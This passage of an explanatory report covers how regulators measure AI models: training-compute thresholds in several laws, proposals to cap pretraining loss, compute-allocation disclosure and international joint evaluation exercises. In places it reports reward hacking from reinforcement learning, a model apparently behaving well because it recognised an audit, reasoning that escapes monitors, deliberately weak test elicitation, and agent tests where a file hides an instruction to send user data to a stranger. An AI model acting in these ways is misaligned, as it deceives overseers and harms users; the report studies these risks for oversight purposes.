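The corrected figure is 87.7 grams, so the carmaker misses its target and gains nothing by letting the gap grow. But the method would let each carmaker keep the gap it started with. Renault's gap averaged about 26 per cent over 2021–2023, and Renault would not have to reduce it to Toyota's level of about 9 per cent. The Commission has until 31 December 2026 to publish its own method for adjusting carmakers' figures from 2030, according to the European Environment Agency.

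### Inputs that are easy to see and outcomes that matter more

Mitchell's study makes a strong case for measuring an input, such as equipment, when outcomes are hard to observe. But checking equipment would not have caught the problem with Volkswagen's diesels. They had pollution controls, so they would have passed an inspection for required parts, even though their software turned the controls down on the road. A plug-in hybrid's battery is just as easy to inspect, but it doesn't reduce emissions if nobody charges it.

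Separate ballast tanks, by contrast, work without the crew's cooperation. They keep sea water from mixing with the cargo, and a captain gains nothing by putting the water in the cargo tanks instead. A regulator can reasonably measure an input instead of an outcome when the measured party cannot easily have the input without producing the outcome. Otherwise the regulator has to measure the outcome at least some of the time, in conditions that the measured party cannot predict or recognise.

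Measuring outcomes takes longer than checking equipment and needs more cooperation. A port inspector can check a tanker's equipment before it sails, but full data from cars' fuel meters arrive about three years after registration, because garages collect much of the data during servicing, and only if the owner consents. The EU's proposed correction would combine the two approaches, using a laboratory test to judge each model before it goes on sale and road data to adjust the carmaker's results later.

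## What has been agreed about counting training compute, and is it still the right quantity?

Training compute appeals to regulators because it is an input, which a developer can calculate before anyone has tested the model and often before training starts. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have all put training compute thresholds into law, but they do not all count compute the same way, and there is no international rule for counting it. In December 2026, the American developer Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the threshold used in three of the four laws.

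### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method works from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes 6 FLOP in all:

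training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is below 100 per cent because they spend some of the time waiting for data. Suppose the developer's logs show 4,000 H100s running for 66 days, or 5.7 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the total is 4,000 × 5.7 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 9.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

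Either method can give the wrong total. An outsider who knew the number of chips but guessed a utilisation of 45 per cent would get a total just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The design method goes wrong if someone uses the wrong number of parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. If the 100 billion parameters in the example were the active part of a trillion-parameter model, using the larger figure would overstate the total tenfold.

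Chips also do work that makes no difference to the finished model. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward step adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which would raise the example from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The first formula leaves this work out, but a log of everything the chips did would include it.

### What belongs in the total

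After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. Generating a token takes only a forward step, which uses 2 FLOP per parameter, but the number of tokens can be huge.

The table adds these to the same model. The 15 trillion pretraining tokens already include the synthetic tokens, so the third line adds only the compute used to generate them.

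| Work counted | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: the model writes a trillion tokens and trains on them | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Synthetic data: a model with 500 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 10.8 × 10²⁴ |
| An earlier training run that the developer discarded | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 12.8 × 10²⁴ |

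The model is below 10²⁵ FLOP if a rule counts only the first two lines, but above it if the third is included. The total also depends on how each line is defined. If the developer discards nine out of ten attempts in reinforcement learning and still trains on a trillion tokens, the model has to generate ten trillion. Reinforcement learning then uses 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold without any synthetic data, but only if the discarded attempts count.

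### Four laws, two thresholds

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What the total includes | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's 2025 guidelines | Above 10²⁵ | Pretraining, synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before release | None based on the firm's size, but a developer can argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities | Duties began in August 2025 |
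| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | The original run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California, after amendments | Revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
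| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ or more | Cumulative computation used for training | The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious and widespread risk | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

Both American laws still used 10²⁶ in December 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news site.

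California's list does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic data, but the EU's guidelines do. If a developer's figures were all ten times those in the example, its total without synthetic data would be 9.8 × 10²⁵, and it could argue that California's law does not cover its model. With synthetic data, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶, and the law would apply. The model would exceed the EU's much lower threshold either way.

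The guidelines also let a developer use any estimation method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is generous near the threshold, because a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ could have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵.

No treaty or international standard specifies how developers should count training compute. The EU's guidelines come closest, since they apply to any developer that offers its models in the EU's 27 countries. They are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will interpret the law. A developer that sells in both Europe and California could save itself trouble by counting everything the EU asks for and reporting that figure everywhere. The European rule would then spread outwards from a large market without negotiation, as Simmons describes. Developers keep their totals secret, so it is hard to see whether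 this is happening.

### Advice from the industry and from the EU's experts

The most detailed advice from developers is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It recommends that developers:

- count every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, unlike the American chip rating TPP;
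- leave out repeated calculations that only save memory;
- leave out discarded versions and branches of a model;
- count several models as one if the developer combined them and trained the result further, but not if they only work side by side, like a chat model and its safety filter;
- ignore small steps in the calculation if together they change the total by less than 5 per cent;
- report only the best variant of each underlying model in a given period, such as six months.

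The Forum prefers the design method because it is more precise, and would accept the hardware method for a first look.

Several of these principles lower the total or reduce the number of models a firm has to report, and the Forum's members are the firms with the most to report. Their reasons are still worth considering. Leaving out calculations repeated to save memory makes sense because the repetition does not improve the finished model. The case for leaving out discarded runs is weaker. The Forum argues that the final model does not explicitly include any information from them, but engineers often learn from a failed run which settings to use in the next one.

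The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by four outside experts that does not represent the official position of the Centre or the Commission. It recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of a released model, with exclusions only where clear criteria allow them. The developer would therefore have to justify what it leaves out. A discarded run would probably be excluded under this test too, so the industry and the outside experts are closer on that point than one might expect.

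The study also covers when developers would report their training compute and how to check their figures, which the Forum's brief does not. A developer would notify the authorities when it commits resources to pretraining, before using them. An auditor could check a declared total by comparing the results of the two methods. Because the methods rely on different records, a developer reporting a false figure would have to falsify both the training data and the chip logs consistently. For undeclared runs, the study discusses monitoring large groups of chips and protecting whistleblowers.

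Erben and colleagues admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before the link between pretraining compute and capability weakened. Developers were getting better answers by letting models reason for longer after training, which adds nothing to training compute. They were also updating models so often that it was hard to say which version a compute total belonged to. Four governments have already legislated on training compute, whereas none ever enacted the premature "legal ohm" of 1884.

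### Frontier models below the threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models used, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more compute.

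*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. That rules out the easiest explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining. But the word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on the same page that Anthropic's very largest models could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP. The disclosure shows that a model can be at the frontier of its time with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that the strongest model at the end of 2026 used less than that.

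Algorithmic progress is awkward for any fixed threshold. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability after *t* years is:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

Suppose that training efficiency triples every year and that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. In 2027 it takes 3.3 × 10²⁵, in 2028 it takes 1.1 × 10²⁵, and early in 2029 it drops below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ as well. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ takes less than 16 months.

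Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. In the example, lowering the threshold this way would gain about two years at the slower rate of progress. McCandlish argued that using 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. A firm is easier to believe when it asks for rules against its own interest, but this disclosure also advertised its engineers' skill, and outsiders cannot check the compute totals.

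The United States kept raising its threshold for exported computers, but whether a compute threshold for AI should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the leading models should rise as developers spend more, while one meant to catch models with a particular dangerous capability should fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues chose the first purpose and suggested using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That works only if the models trained with the most compute are also the most capable, and an efficient developer can now have a frontier model below the threshold while a less efficient one has a weaker model above it.

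Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further than McCandlish in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He expects that, as AI speeds up research, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. Compute would still matter, because the research behind such a model takes many experiments, but the total for a single run would be a poor measure of what the model could do. 机器之心 gives the fullest account of the article.

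### A proposal to limit pretraining loss

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should instead compare their models by pretraining loss and build shared safety standards on it.

To measure the loss, a developer gives the model text it has not trained on and records the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69, and if it always gives 0.8, its loss is 0.22. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 1.25 in these two cases, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

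Pachocki's idea was that developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone. 机器之心 lists the reasons for choosing this measure:

- One number sums up a broad range of abilities.
- Models do not max it out as quickly as they do ordinary benchmarks.
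- It can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.
- Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may bring new risks.

A limit on loss would also deal with the problem that Anthropic's disclosure raised. A better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss without extra compute, so the limit would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expected further transformative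 abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

OpenAI might reach 0.70 soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the gap between 0.732 and 0.70 would close in two and a half months. This is a rough extrapolation from less than a year of data. Governments took over a year to agree even on a new formula for rating computers, and companies that wanted a limit above 0.70 would have to agree on it much faster.

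The acceleration might not be entirely real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admitted its test set was small. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the change.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems Pachocki had named with the proposal: losses are hard to compare across companies, they do not correspond to tests that anyone can act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and their minimum is unknown. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss cannot fall to zero, but its minimum might be just below the losses of today's models or far below them.

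### Why the companies' figures cannot be compared

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own losses. They fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest release as of December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. For example, Fable 5.2's reported loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the two models score similarly on Anthropic's capability index, at 179.4 and 176.4.

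The units differ partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A company that changes how it splits text can make its own old and new figures incomparable in the same way, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI's figures may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

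Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the choice of text would still matter. Code is more repetitive than conversation, so it is usually easier for a model to predict. OpenAI's code may also be more familiar to OpenAI's models than to a rival's.

The obvious remedy is for an independent body to keep a reference text secret and score every company's models on it, much as laboratories tested insulin against the same powder. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could do this fairly easily. They are probably right that it would put every model on one scale.

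It is less clear that the same loss would then mean the same thing for each company. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's loss on one set of text relates to its loss on others and its performance on practical tasks. That relationship depended mostly on the pretraining data and the method of splitting text into tokens, and much less on the model's size or even large changes in its design. Two companies that train on different data could therefore have models with the same loss on the reference text but different abilities elsewhere. Insulin researchers had a similar difficulty with slow-acting insulin.

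### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will become after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

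| Model | Pretraining loss, on the company's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
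| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's models as released to the public, so scores are not strictly comparable between the two companies, but this does not affect comparisons among OpenAI's models.

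The figures for 2026 support Pachocki better. Among Anthropic's recent models, a lower loss nearly always goes with a higher score. The one exception is the unreleased model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a slightly lower score, and Anthropic may not have finished training it for release. Kaplan's best examples come from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining was barely advancing. A limit on loss would have roughly the same effect, so those years may be a better guide than 2026 to what the limit would achieve.

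Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to estimate the effect using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability still rose over time at 52 per cent of the speed of the leading open models, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75. The result did not depend on whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. If it also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more money and people into reinforcement learning, and capability might then rise faster than in these models.

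This first objection shows that a limit on loss would be incomplete, as Pachocki had already admitted. Larsen and colleagues also accept this but still think the limit would do more good than harm.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, they could change how they reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of pretraining, or train the model to do something other than predict the next token. The test text might also be in a format the model rarely saw in training. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and companies would not lose sales over a higher loss because customers do not pay for a low one.

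Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to deceive.

An AI developer under this kind of limit would want its model to look worse than it is, unlike the European carmakers, who made their emissions look better than they were. Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to distort in that direction, since the company would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport its results. Misreporting might be easier than Kaplan suggests, because a company could use poor capability elicitation in the official test and keep its best methods for customers. An auditor who used the product might still notice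 the difference, but could not check pretraining loss in the same way, because there is no product to compare it with.

The third objection is that the limit would push companies towards a more dangerous way of training. Unable to improve pretraining, they would apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where it would not count towards the limit. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each rewarding the model for certain results. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach the model to get high scores instead of doing what its developers meant.

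As evidence, Kaplan published misalignment scores for four models that had gone through the same later training. These scores come from an automated audit of how often a model behaves in ways its developers did not want, and lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

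This is weak evidence. Four models with no real differences would come out in this order by chance one time in 24. Kaplan also conceded that Fable 5.2 seemed to be the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The comparison shows that larger base models scored better after similar training, but it does not test what happens when a company gives a small model much more reinforcement learning than usual.

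OpenAI worries more about a risk on the other side. Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less to read. Kaplan replied that the monitoring models can improve at the same pace. Neither company has published evidence that settles which risk is greater.

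Any limit on training that leaves research alone has a further problem. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would go on discovering better algorithms without using them. If a rival stole these algorithms, or if the companies dropped the limit, capabilities could jump quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, although such research would be harder to define and check than a training run.

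Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement after training: a general capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures for how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators with much the same access as employees would test the strongest unreleased models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. A company would also wait some days before using a new model in its own research. This is more complete than a limit on loss, but it loses the main advantage of Pachocki's proposal, which is that one number could be enough to determine whether a company had kept its promise. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree more about which measurement should be grounds for stopping a training run than about what to measure.

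### Publishing how companies use their compute

If better algorithms matter more than the size of any one run, it makes sense to count the compute used to find them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published its own first figures and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations enough access to monitor them.

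*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) described a stricter version in November, with regular disclosures and an independent auditor. In its example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 per cent for serving customers, 4 per cent for safeguards and 4 per cent for other research, while 7 per cent is idle.

A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation can do about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. With the shares in the example, 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of that goes to capabilities research. Training a frontier model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 6 per cent of the research compute. Every law with a compute threshold counts only that 6 per cent, plus any compute for generating synthetic data that its rules include.

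Measuring a whole company's compute also removes some of the counting questions. Discarded runs and failed reinforcement learning attempts count toward the total, whichever model they belong to. An auditor can check that total against the number of chips and how long they ran, and hiding a large data centre is harder than leaving a few experiments out of a model's history.

The difficulty is deciding what each hour of computing was for. A safety experiment may also make a model more capable, and a company under pressure to do less capabilities research would have reason to classify borderline work as something else, just as banks had reason to underestimate their own risks. An auditor can confirm from the logs that a job ran on 5,000 chips for a week, but needs to understand the research to classify it. Computing used to serve customers can also contribute to training, because a company can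 train its next model on the current model's responses to them. Larsen and Dean list that share separately in their example.

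## What has been agreed about how to evaluate AI models?

Governments also test AI models directly, because a compute total does not show what a model can do. Nine countries and the European Union have been working on shared methods since November 2024. By late 2026 they had published three joint testing exercises, a list of eight principles and one guide for evaluators. None of these is binding, and the guide does not cover tests of AI agents or of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with crimes.

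### The Network and its change of name

The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. The American hosts hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance", according to a fact sheet on the launch from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards laboratory (2024). China was not a founding member and was still not on the list in July 2026, so the Network began developing its methods without one of the two countries that train most of the leading models.

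The members also agreed in 2024 that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria do not specify how to run a test.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, and the Network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its work narrowed from safety in general to the science of evaluation. Britain coordinates the Network in 2026. The American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, earlier in 2025. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI said it takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The narrower task may have made it easier for the United States to stay, much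 as the Group of Scientific Experts could include countries that disagreed about banning nuclear tests.

### One model, three scores

The joint exercises are the Network's closest equivalent to the interlaboratory comparisons run by national measurement laboratories. In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, which contains questions about short passages, including some that the passage does not answer. The scores below, in per cent, come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

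| Institute | Maths | Reading | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning before the answer |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text it let the model write. Once Singapore corrected for these differences, the gap almost disappeared.

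The British and American maths scores still differ by 1.6 points. The margins in the table match the standard errors expected from GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points. If the institutes had drawn different questions, a gap of two standard errors would arise by chance about one time in 20. They used the same questions, which should have brought their scores closer together, so a small difference in method probably remained. The British institute seems to have used different worked examples, which might explain the gap.

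The reading scores differed by up to 9.4 points even though nobody made a mistake. SQuAD gives partial credit using F1, a measure that combines precision (how much of the answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it contains). If the right answer is "Paris" and the model writes "in Paris, France", one word in three is right, so precision is 1/3, and the whole right answer is there, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 50 per cent. Instructions about how to phrase an answer can therefore raise the score without improving the model's understanding.

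The American institute had spent extra time improving its instructions, so its score of 82.7 is a better estimate of what the model can do with some help, while Britain's 73.3 is a better estimate of what somebody would get from a plain request. Readers need a description of the set-up to interpret either figure.

### Ten languages and a lenient judge

In the first exercise, the American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise examined whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced it on 10 February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, with Singapore, Japan and Britain as lead authors. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for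 LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

The institutes started with 699 English prompts and translated all or some of them into nine other languages, including Mandarin, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Many of the prompts were requests for help with crimes, copyright violations or breaches of privacy, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with the prompts. A third model classified each response as acceptable or not, and people from the institutes then graded the responses as well.

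Human graders rated an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The judge's grades differed from the human grades on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones, and more than 5 per cent in each of four other languages.

The judge and the human graders disagreed most often when the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. One French prompt told the model to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012". The judge marked the secret as safe even though the reply contained the password. The true rate of disagreement may have been higher than reported, because the human graders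 could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. The institutes kept the verdicts separate in the next exercise.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. An English prompt asked the model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. The Canadian graders, who handled Cantonese, objected to a prompt that treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as under copyright, because its copyright in Canada ended in 2016. A response can therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another, and better measurement will not remove that difference.

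This exercise was a weaker interlaboratory comparison than the first. The reported results come from a single run per language, and Singapore did nearly all of the work. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups. Otherwise, the institutes mainly compared a machine's grades with people's and did not check whether different institutes would get the same result.

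### Agents that commit fraud and hack computers

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that can act using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests.

Singapore led the first set, which covered fraud and leaks of private information. The agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nobody would be harmed. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger.

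One agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, so a more capable agent could score higher without being any more careful. On some of the innocent tasks, an agent failed if it could not use its tools, and in English about 30 per cent of innocent tasks ended because the agent could not carry them out.

This time there were two judge models. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter, so no single correction would work for every language.

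Britain led the second set of tests, on hacking, and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two models on Intercode, a benchmark with 79 tasks, and Cybench, which has 40 harder ones. They gave the models ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the amount of randomness in the model's choices. Most of these changes made little difference, though one model did worse with more randomness. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. With the standard instructions, the two models succeeded on 67.5 and 56.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5 and 8.2 per cent on Cybench.

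Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task named the file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The models could have worked around many of these faults, so it is uncertain how many failures the faults caused.

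The exercise also showed that a model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators treat repeated attempts. One of the models solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. If a model succeeds at a task on 30 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who averages the attempts gives it 30 per cent. An evaluator who checks whether it succeeds at least once in ten attempts will find that it does 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The second measure is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught.

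*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of all three exercises to see what each institute did. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. They also do not show whether the two countries chose this role, and an institute may have done work that was not recorded.

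The division of labour matters if countries want mutual recognition of their evaluations. National measurement laboratories trust one another's certificates partly because each has measured the same object with its own equipment. Only three AI institutes have published side-by-side scores from a similar exercise, which covered one model that is now two years old. Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026.

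### How two careful evaluators get different scores

The Japanese results from the second exercise show how much a score can depend on the grader. The judge and the human graders assessed the same 400 responses from each model:

| | Judge model | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| First model, unacceptable responses | 41 | 81 |
| First model, score | 89.75% | 79.75% |
| Second model, unacceptable responses | 11 | 30 |
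| Second model, score | 97.25% | 92.5% |

Now suppose that evaluator A uses the judge and evaluator B uses people. Both test the first model, and each draws its own 400 prompts from the same large collection. Some prompts are harder than others, so both scores depend partly on luck. The standard error of a score *s* from *n* prompts is:

√(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is 1.5 percentage points for A and 2.0 for B, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(1.5² + 2.0²), or 2.5. On average A's score will be 10 points higher than B's, and 95 per cent of the time it will be between about 5 and 15 points higher. If each used 1,600 prompts, the standard errors would halve and the range would narrow to between 7.5 and 12.5. Adding more prompts would not close the 10-point gap, because it comes from the graders.

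The evaluators could correct for the judge's leniency. People rejected 40 of the 359 responses that the judge accepted, or 11.1 per cent, and accepted none that it rejected. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of a much larger set of responses, the corrected score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.111), or 80 per cent, which is close to the score people would have given.

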